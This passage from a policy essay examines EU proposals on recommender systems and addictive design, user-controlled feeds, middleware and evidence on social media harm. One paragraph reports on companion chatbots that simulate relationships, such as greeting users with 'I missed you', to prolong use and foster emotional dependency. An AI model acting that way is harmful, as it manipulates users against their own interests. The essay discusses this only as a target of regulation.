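- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose a benefit, such as a streak of daily visits.

Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, reports that Article 10, which covers recommender systems, would require companies to avoid exploiting a minor's vulnerability or attention and to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health. They would have to give the most weight to preferences that minors state explicitly, switch off by default any recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals, and stop using personal data collected outside the service. They could not suggest content that puts a minor's privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from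 repeated exposure.

Suppose a sixteen-year-old has told a video service that she likes astronomy, but she tends to linger on videos about dieting. A feed that predicts watch time will show her more diet videos. Under Article 10, the feed would take account of her stated interest in astronomy and ignore her lingering unless somebody changed the default. Even if diet videos reached her some other way, the company would have to consider how fifty of them together might affect her, as well as whether each one was acceptable.

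A like is harder to classify because the viewer taps it deliberately, but usually to react to a post rather than to instruct the feed. If likes count as stated preferences, a company could comply and still run a feed rather like today's.

The European Parliament asked for more than this in November 2025, when its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors and a minimum age of 16 for social media (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission settled on the following tiers.

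| Age | Account on a social network or video-sharing platform | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None; from age 3, a guardian may give access to a children's video service through the guardian's own account | No recommendations; one hour a day at most |
| 13–14 | Only an account that a guardian sets up and controls | One hour a day at most; the guardian can approve contacts in advance |
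| 15–17 | The teenager's own account | Articles 9 and 10 apply |
| 18 and over | The adult's own account | Articles 9 and 10 no longer apply once the service has established the user's age |

The Commission ties its age limit to design by applying it only to services with at least one of five risky features: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from outside a user's existing connections, and designs that encourage uninterrupted or repeated use. Without that link, an age limit would seem out of place in a law about design, since it keeps children away from a service without improving it. A new network could avoid the limit by leaving out all five features, for example by showing only friends' posts in a feed that ends. Dreyer observes that every platform with a large audience now has at least one of them.

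Existing platforms would have six months to check their accounts and disable those of users who are under 15 or whose age they can't establish. The limit covers only accounts, so a twelve-year-old could still watch YouTube without one. The rules also exclude messaging services, where many of the risks from strangers arise.

The design rules would also reach some adults. Galissaire explains that they apply by default until a company establishes that a user is over 18. Adults who don't want to prove their age would therefore get the feed designed for teenagers, which some might prefer.

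### What counts as addictive design

The Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Services Act mentions addiction only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties. The recitals refer to interfaces that "may cause addictive behaviour" or "may stimulate behavioural addictions".

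The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act both define addictive features by compulsive or excessive use. The KIDS Act treats these features as a danger to minors, while the Digital Fairness Act, which belongs to consumer law, treats them as unfair commercial practices that exploit consumers of any age, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They welcome many of the Digital Fairness Act's ideas but see open questions about its scope and coherence. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that some of its restrictions cover only minors, which limits its protection of adults. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that the Commission treats addictive features too gently.

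ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the category. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too. The objection has some force against the general wording, since "excessive" is vague without a threshold. It has less force against the list in Article 9 of the KIDS Act, because an inspector can check whether videos start by themselves without deciding whether anyone is addicted. However, companies can invent features that aren't on the list, and the general wording is there to cover those.

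Dutch MP Barbara Kathmann wants to protect adults to the same extent. Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes law banning 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026) reports that her bill of November 2026 would ban endless scrolling, autoplay and manipulative algorithms on all online services, including games, dating apps and streaming. The bill would avoid age checks because everyone would get the same design, but it would also take autoplay away from adults who like it. It may also conflict with EU law, because the Digital Services Act is meant to replace national rules for platforms on the matters it covers.

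### Whether a feature causes addiction

Mbioh's main objection is that the Digital Services Act treats addiction too simply, as something that a particular feature triggers and its removal cures. Psychiatric researchers stress anxiety, depression and low self-esteem, which can lead people to use a platform to cope. Neurological researchers point out that impulse control develops late in teenagers, and twin studies attribute between 21% and 66% of the differences in internet addiction to genes. Behaviourists emphasise unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine, and other researchers look at family conflict, bullying and a lack of anything else to do. Mbioh adds that recommender systems learn from millions of users what keeps people watching. On this account, addiction comes from the interaction of user, design and setting rather than from any single feature.

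This matters in law because a company can defend each feature separately. Mbioh reads "cause" and "stimulate" in the recitals as requiring a close link between one feature and the behaviour, and notes that the harm to well-being must also be "serious". Late-night scrolling that makes many teenagers lose a little sleep might never meet that standard.

This reading is strict. Article 34 also covers foreseeable negative effects on the protection of minors, which Mbioh acknowledges is a lower bar. Mbioh expected the Commission to concentrate on schemes that pay users for engagement and to be more lenient about autoplay and infinite scroll, but in early 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok that targeted both features.

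Defenders of a safety duty can also accept everything Mbioh says about interaction, because a duty to reduce risk requires only that a feature makes harm more probable. Suppose a service has a million teenage users, of whom 20,000 lose a harmful amount of sleep without overnight autoplay and 25,000 do with it. Suppose also that the whole increase falls on 100,000 teenagers who are already anxious or unhappy at home, among whom the number rises from 10,000 to 15,000.

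In this example, autoplay does harm only in combination with a trait of the user. Four in five teenagers who lose sleep would have lost it anyway. Even if a girl with insomnia belonged to the vulnerable group, the chance that autoplay caused it would be only one in three, so she would struggle to prove her case in court. Yet the company could keep 5,000 teenagers from losing sleep by switching autoplay off at night. Safety law often requires precautions in such cases. A shop has to dry a wet floor even though most customers would cross it without falling, and those who fall may have done so partly because of their shoes.

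Article 9 of the KIDS Act fits this reasoning, because a design "likely to encourage" excessive use can breach it before anyone has shown that a particular child was harmed. Mbioh similarly suggests that lawmakers could replace the language of cause with contribution and foreseeability, and look at the cumulative effect of several features on groups of users.

A regulator would still need some evidence for figures equivalent to the 20,000 and the 25,000. Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, doesn't oppose limits on children's access, but finds significant shortcomings in the Commission's analysis of the proposal's impacts. The interaction also affects which remedy makes sense. Switching autoplay off for everyone would inconvenience 900,000 teenagers whom autoplay never harmed. Switching it off only for the vulnerable would avoid that, but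 the company would first have to identify which teenagers are anxious or unhappy, probably by profiling them.

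## The view that users should control their own feeds

Letting adults decide for themselves would spare lawmakers the choice between switching autoplay off for everyone and having companies profile the vulnerable.

Supporters of user control argue that people want different things from their feeds. A nurse on a night shift may want three hours of autoplay to stay awake, while a student with the same app may want it to stop at eleven. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults usually know their own circumstances and feelings better than anyone who might interfere on their behalf. A regulator who writes one rule for the whole EU knows very little about the nurse or the student. Officials who decided which feeds were good for people would also be deciding which lawful posts people should see.

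User control can also close the gap between engagement and considered preference. If the student watches until two and then changes a setting at breakfast, both are her own behaviour, but by breakfast she has had time to think about how she wants to spend her evenings. A feed that follows the setting doesn't have to infer her considered preference from her clicks. The argument fits the preference theory of welfare best, though a hedonist could accept it too if people are reasonable judges of what makes them happy. It works only if people can find and understand the setting, and if the feed keeps it as they left it.

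### A feed without a profile

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests, behaviour or location. Platforms don't have to make the non-profiled feed the default. A social network built around friends can meet the requirement by listing posts by time. TikTok, where most videos come from strangers, announced in 2023 that its European users could switch to videos popular in their area and around the world.

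A non-profiled feed can still reward engagement. A platform could list the posts that drew the most comments in France that day without using anyone's profile, and provocative posts would still do well. The feed can also keep autoplay and endless scrolling. Users also lose any benefits the profile provided. Experiments in which researchers moved people to time-ordered feeds had mixed results.

There are few public figures on how many people choose non-profiled feeds, but a Dutch case shows how a platform can make that choice hard to keep. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed.

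Australia's government proposed a similar option, called "My feed, my way", on 8 September 2026. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), the draft law would force social media platforms to offer an opt-out from algorithmic feeds. It would combine this choice with a duty on digital services to protect under-18s from harmful content, including material on eating disorders, misogyny and dangerous stunts. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed the opt-out as a way to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. That protection would depend on whom they follow, since someone who follows three supplement sellers could still see all their posts.

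### An off switch for compulsive features

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act covers the features surrounding the ranking. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), services would have to let adults disable features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Without the foreseeability test, a company could claim that it designed a feature such as streaks only to be enjoyable.

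Article 17 of the proposal covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of press reports on a leaked draft, also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A user could presumably stop notifications about videos she might like and still be told when a friend replies to her post.

Consumer law traditionally protects decisions to buy, and scrolling costs no money. The proposal covers scrolling by counting the decision to keep using a service as a "transactional decision", which Sibony and colleagues regard as a clarification of existing law. Manipulating someone into staying for another hour could then be unfair even if they never buy anything.

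The switch would also cover AI systems that simulate a relationship to prolong use, such as a companion chatbot that greets its user with "I missed you". The Commission chose a stricter rule for minors. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the KIDS Act proposal would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. With a switch, the regulator would not have to draw that line for adults. But an adult who depends on an AI companion is probably among the least likely to turn off the behaviour that created the dependence.

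The Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force and would allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

### What the Commission counted

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that consumers would avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, according to 东方财富网. That is about €8 billion a year. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, reports that a Commission official earlier estimated that unfair practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, on top of non-material harm such as the effects of addictive design on mental health.

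Including the value of lost time raises the annual benefit to €13.7 billion. If the two figures are comparable, time accounts for between €5 billion and €6 billion a year. That amount depends heavily on the value the Commission put on an hour, which 东方财富网 doesn't give. Economists often value leisure at a person's wage or some fraction of it. At €10 an hour, €5.5 billion would be 550 million hours, or about an hour and a quarter a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Many people spend that long on feeds in a day. The estimate therefore either includes very little scrolling or assigns a very low value to each hour of it.

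Both benefit figures cover the whole Act. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) attributes the savings to lower prices and fewer unwanted subscriptions, so the figures are weak evidence for the value of the off switch.

Businesses would spend an estimated €678 million a year complying with the rules, about a twentieth of the claimed benefit. If the switch worked, people would scroll less and services that sell advertising would also lose revenue, which gives these companies a reason to hope that few people use it.

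### Letting other software do the ranking

A user who dislikes both the platform's ranking and a plain list could have someone else rank the posts. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed opening large platforms to outside ranking services, which it called middleware. A newspaper, a church or a small company could then each offer its own ranking of the same posts. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, already lets outsiders build feeds that its users can choose.

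Personal AI agents could go further by taking instructions in ordinary language, such as "show me my friends' news first and no diet videos". Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) ask in *Agentic AI* whether users could build browser extensions that reorder or filter a feed this way, and who would win if platforms tried to block them.

An agent can work only with the posts that the platform supplies. An agent in the browser could reorder or hide the 35 posts that X sends, but it couldn't recover a post that X's ranking had already discarded. If X allowed it, the agent could load many more batches and choose among them. To rank the full set of candidates, it would need X's cooperation, whether voluntary or required by law.

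Ad blockers faced a similar contest. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s, perhaps one internet user in forty, so a tool can spread widely when it removes an annoyance and people need to install it only once. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began allowing "non-intrusive" advertisements by default and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. A rival, uBlock Origin, refused to do this. A company that offers an agent for feeds could be similarly tempted to take money from those whose posts it is supposed to filter.

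Google, which sells advertising and makes the Chrome browser, announced new rules for extensions in 2019. Ad blockers had been able to inspect and cancel a page's requests as they happened. Under the new rules, they must give Chrome a limited list of instructions in advance. Google cited security and speed, and developers disagree about how much the change weakened blocking. Firefox kept the old method, and uBlock Origin still works fully there.

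Gamba and colleagues conclude that users keep control only where they can collectively challenge technical decisions like this one. They see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other services. Platform providers sit on the board of the foundation that governs the protocol, but user organisations have no formal standing there.

### The burden on the user

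European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Digital Fairness Act still leaves people to protect themselves. EDRi's policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that companies deliberately design, test and profit from the features that users would have to find and disable. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer's experience.

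Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to such features. The figure excludes anyone who opposed action. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that the vast majority of all respondents wanted a firmer stance on deceptive and addictive practices. They also chose to respond, so they may not resemble the average feed user.

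Both Domínguez de Olazábal and Stroebele Romero fear a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, when companies made the consent process for tracking hard to get through and people blamed the law. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that a company could defend a manipulative feature by saying that users can turn it off.

Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, accuses the Commission of "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings". Other parts of the proposal give some protection against that. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules, and the list of banned practices includes repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. A company that made the switch hard to find, or asked users every evening if they wanted autoplay back on, would risk a fine.

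An opt-out, even an easy one, helps least when use is impulsive. Someone who has been meaning to go to bed for an hour is tired, and autoplay has already started the next clip. To turn autoplay off, he would have to stop watching, open the settings and decide against something he is enjoying, and if he could do that, he could also close the app.

Consumer law may not count his tiredness as a vulnerability that companies must respect. The proposal's test of vulnerability includes misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But ordinary exhaustion or loneliness might not be grave enough to qualify, even though Domínguez de Olazábal names both among the states in which people respond differently to commercial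 pressure.

### Defaults and commitments

Supporters of user control can reply that he needs to use the switch only once, and can do it the next morning. That works if the setting lasts, which is why the Amsterdam ruling matters more than it might seem. But even a lasting setting doesn't help people who never open the settings, because they stay on the default feed.

Defaults can be very powerful. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, against 49% among similar employees who had to sign up. Annoyance might lead people to change a feed setting more quickly than a pension choice, but defaults are likely to influence feed users in the same direction.

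The best default depends on how many people want a feature and how many will change a setting they dislike. Suppose a million adults use a service, 600,000 of them would on reflection prefer autoplay off, and one person in ten changes a setting they dislike. If autoplay starts on, 460,000 people end up with what they want. If it starts off, 640,000 do. If only 300,000 preferred it off, starting with it on would be better, because 730,000 people would end up with what they want, compared with 370,000 if it started off.

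People may be quicker to turn autoplay on than to turn it off, though. Someone who wants autoplay notices its absence whenever a video ends, and the company would have an incentive to help her turn it on. If six in ten of those who wanted autoplay turned it on, starting with it off would suit 720,000 people even in the less favourable case, almost as many as starting with it on. This makes an off default easier to defend for autoplay than for a feature whose absence people wouldn't notice.

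The Social Democrats want recommendations to be non-personalised by default and addictive features to be off unless the user explicitly agrees to them. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) similarly says that features that encourage people to spend time or money should be off by default. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, answered critics that many consumers want these features and that "for adults, we want choice and transparency". A protective default would leave adults that choice, but officials would have to judge what most people would prefer, and user control was meant to avoid that sort of judgement.

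A service could instead make new users choose, with neither answer selected in advance. If every service did so, people would soon click through the question as they do with cookie notices. A single phone or browser setting that every service had to follow would mean they only had to choose once. California already requires many businesses to honor a browser signal that opts visitors out of the sale of their data.

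Commitments made in advance deal more directly with impulse. A user might decide at breakfast that autoplay should stop at eleven at night, and the service could make any reversal wait until the next day. Britain's Gambling Commission applies a similar rule to online betting, where a customer can lower a spending limit at once but has to wait 24 hours to raise it. The customer sets the limit, so nobody else decides how much betting is good for him. The delay will sometimes be a nuisance, for instance to someone who is ill and wants to watch all night.

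Many people won't make such a commitment. When a bank in the Philippines offered customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or goal they had chosen, 28% accepted, according to Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006). Some of the others didn't need it, but people who underestimate their own impulsiveness would also refuse.

Better controls would also do little to prevent harm to other people. If someone carefully chooses an angry political feed and still endorses that choice later, the feed matches his considered preference, but what he does after reading it may harm others. And if most people keep engagement ranking, publishers will keep writing for it, so people who switch to time-ordered feeds will still see the same provocative posts.

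## The view that ranking needs no special safety duties

Some people would let companies decide which controls to offer users, rather than require any. They think a feed that people choose to use probably does them some good, that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify new rules, and that ordinary law can deal with companies that deceive or injure their users.

R Street, an American free-market think tank, advises legislators in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) to trust markets and give users more power. The law professor Jane Bambauer argues in *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?* (2025) that rules against "addictive" features would restrict speech and weaken competition. The economist Tyler Cowen opposed Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s in a December 2025 column whose subtitle blamed "bad data and worse logic".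 However, people who oppose a ban may still accept a safety duty, which is less blunt.

### The price of leaving

Adults use Instagram voluntarily, and if they keep using it, most economists will infer that they get something out of it. Because the service is free, there is no price to show how much. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) estimated the amount by offering people money to stop using such services.

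They recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users in the summer of 2016 and another a year later. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a payment that varied from $1 to $1,000. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. Half the users would have given it up for the month for $48.49 in 2016 and for $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals, $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, overlap so much that the fall could be due to chance.

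Because users pay nothing, the whole sum counts as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. A larger survey using hypothetical payments put the median value of all social media at $322 a year in 2017 and that of search engines at $17,530, though such estimates are rough. The social media figure is lower than twelve monthly payments for Facebook alone, perhaps because the survey also covered people who don't use Facebook.

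Later estimates are also large. *How Much Is Your Favorite Free App Worth to You?* (Savchuk, 2024) describes a study of nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries. Fewer than a fifth would leave Facebook for a month for $5, and more than three-quarters would for $100. The researchers used these answers and a ranking of other services to value ten digital goods, including Google Search and YouTube, at over $2.5 trillion a year. They partnered with Meta, which had no veto over the results. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) found mean values from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. A few very attached users can pull up a mean, so these figures aren't comparable with the medians from 2016 and 2017.

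All these figures are for a whole service, including its messages, photographs and groups, but a safety duty would change only part of it. If a woman would need $48 to give up Facebook for a month, and $45 to give up a version whose feed wasn't ranked for engagement, then engagement ranking is worth $3 a month to her. The studies weren't designed to measure that difference.

What users lose by leaving a platform also depends on who stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three conditions.

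| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Would want, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Would want, to leave if the researchers were paying other participants at their university to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay, to have all participants leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok. Quitting while others stayed would make the user another $55 worse off, for a total of $79, so staying is sensible even for someone who wishes TikTok didn't exist. Students who felt this way most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. The researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which students valued even when everyone would lose them, so general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result.

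A second reply is that, on a hedonist account of welfare, the sum people demand to leave a platform is poor evidence of their welfare. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) describes experiments in which people felt happier after a month off Facebook but still wanted a significant sum to stay off.

Still, many users do seem to value these services for their own sake. Of the Instagram users, 46% would have paid to remove it from their campus, compared with 60% of TikTok users. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may mind being left out more than their parents would. The trap also exists because other people use the service, and a different ranking formula wouldn't change that. In a 2026 Brookings paper, the researchers argue that their results particularly support rules on design features that worsen the fear of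 missing out. One such feature might be a notification that six friends have posted since yesterday.

### Habit and addiction

Psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think most heavy use of social media is habit, an automatic response to a cue, such as taking out a phone in a queue. Addiction, by contrast, typically involves cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises their research. Of 380 American adults who used Instagram, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2%, about eight people, had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that journalists encourage this overestimate. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit".

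The researchers then tested the addiction label on another 824 users. Before answering questions, some read a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive use is addictive and thought about their own "addictive" use. The others answered the same questions without this introduction. Two minutes of it made people feel less in control, blame themselves and the app more, and recall more failed attempts to cut back, according to *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt. Techdirt concludes that lawsuits over addictive design may harm users by spreading the label. It accepts that companies design for engagement and that some people use social media in ways that damage their lives.

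The users in the first survey were 44 years old on average, and neither survey included teenagers. It is also hard to separate excessive use from addiction because there is no official diagnosis, as the psychologist Esther Rincón points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). *Social media addiction*, a paper on its links with personality and distress, cites a meta-analysis in which the average rate was 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strictly addiction was defined, and results ranged from 0 to 82%. Some of the 18% may have meant only that they use Instagram more than they would like.

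The study gives more reason to reject the word than to reject rules on design. If cues trigger the habit, removing them should weaken it. The recommendations accompanying the study include turning off notifications, and a design rule could require the company to do that instead of the user. A service can also keep people without addicting them. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports on research at the University of New South Wales in which users stay on a harmful network because leaving it would be worse.

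The low rate of symptoms gives legislators another reason to name specific features instead of relying on the word "compulsive", which courts might interpret as a clinical term. But on a service with 50 million adult users, even a 2% rate would mean a million people with symptoms.

### Unproven harm and absent harm

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has followed thousands of 10-to-14-year-olds in studies since 2008. Depressed girls used social media more, but their use didn't seem to predict later depression, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. Odgers said in a 2026 TED talk that social media did not emerge from this research as a major cause of teenagers' symptoms. UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone* reports that she considers the mental health of parents and other caregivers by far the strongest predictor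 of children's mental health.

In *We don’t know how social media bans will affect youth* (2026), Odgers, Monika Lind and Stephen Schueller reviewed experiments that restricted social media use and found that none had tested the young people whom bans would cover. They also said 40% of the experiments found no effect or a harmful one.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* collected criticisms of the article. Paloma Llaneza, a lawyer, noted that Odgers sits on an advisory committee at YouTube, and objected that the article calls the experiments too weak to support bans but relies on them to say the effects are small. Josep Maria Suelves, a public health researcher, pointed out that most of the experiments found benefits, and that the article doesn't adequately explain how its authors chose the experiments.

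Platformer objects that Odgers leaves out direct harms. In another chapter of the World Happiness Report, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch find "overwhelming evidence" of such harms, including cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). They call the evidence on depression and anxiety "compelling". Sextortion supports a duty on the whole service more clearly than a duty on ranking, because a blackmailer needs a way to contact a child, whatever the feed shows.

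Sceptics sometimes treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. The Spectator Australia's *There is no evidence that social media harms children’s mental health* (2026) describes researchers "scouring a great desert looking for puddles", which is a complaint about how little they know. One expert told the Science Media Centre in London that they knew of no high-quality study that had tested the effects of removing or substantially reducing social media use among healthy under-18s.

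Small experiments can also miss a real effect. One meta-analysis that Llaneza cites found that restricting social media improved well-being by 0.17 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, an experiment with 100 people in each group would miss it about 78% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 540 people in each group.

Studies can just as easily find harms that don't exist. The economist Arnold Kling, in *On Social Media Bans for Minors*, warns that researchers can look for twenty kinds of harm and publish the one that is statistically significant. If all twenty were absent and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 64%. Kling also asks whether the studies weigh benefits against harms.

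If ranking does no harm, a safety duty has only drawbacks. If harm is unproven, the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. A mistaken ban cuts teenagers off from friends and support, while an unnecessary duty to test a new feature mainly wastes money and delays the feature. The duty would also produce some of the missing evidence, since companies can run experiments that outsiders can't. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health. A small average could mean a slight effect on nearly everyone or a serious one on a few, and a company with detailed records is well placed to find out which.

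Odgers isn't against every duty. She wants to hold large technology companies "more accountable" and tax them to pay for teachers, parks and mental health programmes. She also told Smithsonian Magazine that people should ask how to design safe and supportive online spaces.

### What duties would cost

Personalised ranking saves people the work of searching. R Street cites AllTrails, an app that recommends hikes near the user. A US Senate bill of 2021 would have required even small services to offer a feed that left out personal data unless the user had provided it for that purpose. R Street argues that this would have made many services useless by default. If 100 million people each spent an extra half-minute a day searching for something worth watching, together they would lose about 830,000 hours a day.

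Bambauer worries most about competition. When Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to time-ordered feeds in an experiment, they used those services less and spent much more time on TikTok and YouTube. She says TikTok had overtaken larger rivals by matching videos to people better, and that a rule against competing this way would give today's dominant companies "a large, government-created moat". Daron Acemoglu, an economist who thinks free-speech protection doesn't extend to ranking systems, agrees about the likely effect. In August 2026 he said that a rule removing algorithmic feeds would leave Facebook working but end TikTok's business model, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

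Compliance also costs small firms more per user. If a risk assessment costs €500,000, a service with 100,000 users pays €5 per user, and one with 100 million pays half a cent. The Digital Services Act reduces this problem by reserving its systemic-risk assessments for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A growing rival would still become subject to the heaviest duties just as it became a serious threat to the leaders, though it could probably afford them by then.

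Supporters of a duty can answer Bambauer that Meta's experiment shows which feed people spend more time on, and people can spend more time on a service without being well served by it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can also gain users by making it more unpleasant not to use its service. And if every large service had to follow the same rule, none would lose users to a rival by obeying it. That answer works for a limit on autoplay or notifications, but it doesn't help a company like TikTok if the rule forbids all personalised ranking, since TikTok has no large network of friends to rely on instead.

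Fear of penalties can also make a company hide lawful posts. R Street calculates that a moderation system with 99.9% accuracy would make hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day on a platform with 350 million daily uploads, and warns that filters for self-harm or eating disorders could catch support groups. When harmful posts are rare, a larger share of the posts a filter hides are harmless. Suppose 1% of a million posts about food encourage eating disorders, and a filter catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9,000 harmful posts and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of the posts it hides will be harmless.

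Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, makes a related complaint about verdicts against social media companies in 2026. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports that he expects companies to redesign their services in ways that will "almost certainly harm many other communities" that benefit from the services and had no voice at the trial.

Officials may also end up deciding what is good to watch. Under another American bill of 2021, the health secretary would have defined the "health misinformation" for which platforms could be liable. The EU's KIDS Act proposal raises a milder version of the problem, because it would have companies evaluate recommendations to minors by their quality, which somebody has to define. Bambauer recalls that adults once blamed comic books, radio, television and video games for social decline. The comparison is limited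 because those media didn't adapt to each child, but this history is a good reason to ask for evidence.

The objections about hidden posts and official taste are weak against a limit on autoplay but much stronger against duties like Britain's to keep certain kinds of content out of children's feeds.

### Whether existing law is enough

R Street notes that people who are defrauded or defamed already have legal remedies. Sceptics can add that consumer law forbids companies from misleading customers, child-protection law punishes adults who exploit children, and ordinary liability law lets injured people claim damages.

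Recent cases give this argument some support. By 2025, 41 state attorneys general had joined a coalition suing Meta over algorithms that they said hurt young users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube over addictive design. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, a newsletter that campaigns against children's use of social media, reports that the companies had argued there was no scientific evidence of harm to adolescents' mental health. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a guide for courts published by Harvard's school of public health, treats engagement-based ranking as a product design to which judges can apply existing civil law.

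However, many sceptics don't want general law to go that far. Bambauer thinks American law may block many of these claims, partly because it may protect ranking as speech, and Goldman fears the consequences of the verdicts. Anyone who argues both that ordinary liability is enough and that it doesn't cover feeds leaves injured users with very little legal recourse.

Lawsuits also suit some injuries better than others, because each plaintiff usually has to show a particular harm and its cause. That is hard for a girl who might have slept badly even without autoplay. *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026), in a Harvard law journal, proposes that courts treat compulsive use itself as an injury and let users claim a fixed sum if one of the largest companies failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. Hardly anyone would sue alone for $100, but if two million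 people each won that amount, the company would owe $200 million. This would be a new duty, but courts would enforce it, so it might appeal to a sceptic who trusts judges more than regulators.

General law already covers a company that tells parents its service is safe when its own research has found otherwise. A special safety duty adds the most to this when nobody has lied and each person's loss is small, because it can require companies to look for harm before anyone knows enough to sue.

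## Does engagement track what is good for users?

A special duty to look for harm is worthwhile mainly if the harm may not show up in the metrics companies already track. When people stay longer after a change, companies tend to conclude that people like it, and economists who infer welfare from continued use reason similarly. That inference can be wrong even when a company only wants to please its users.

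### An impulsive self and a reflective self

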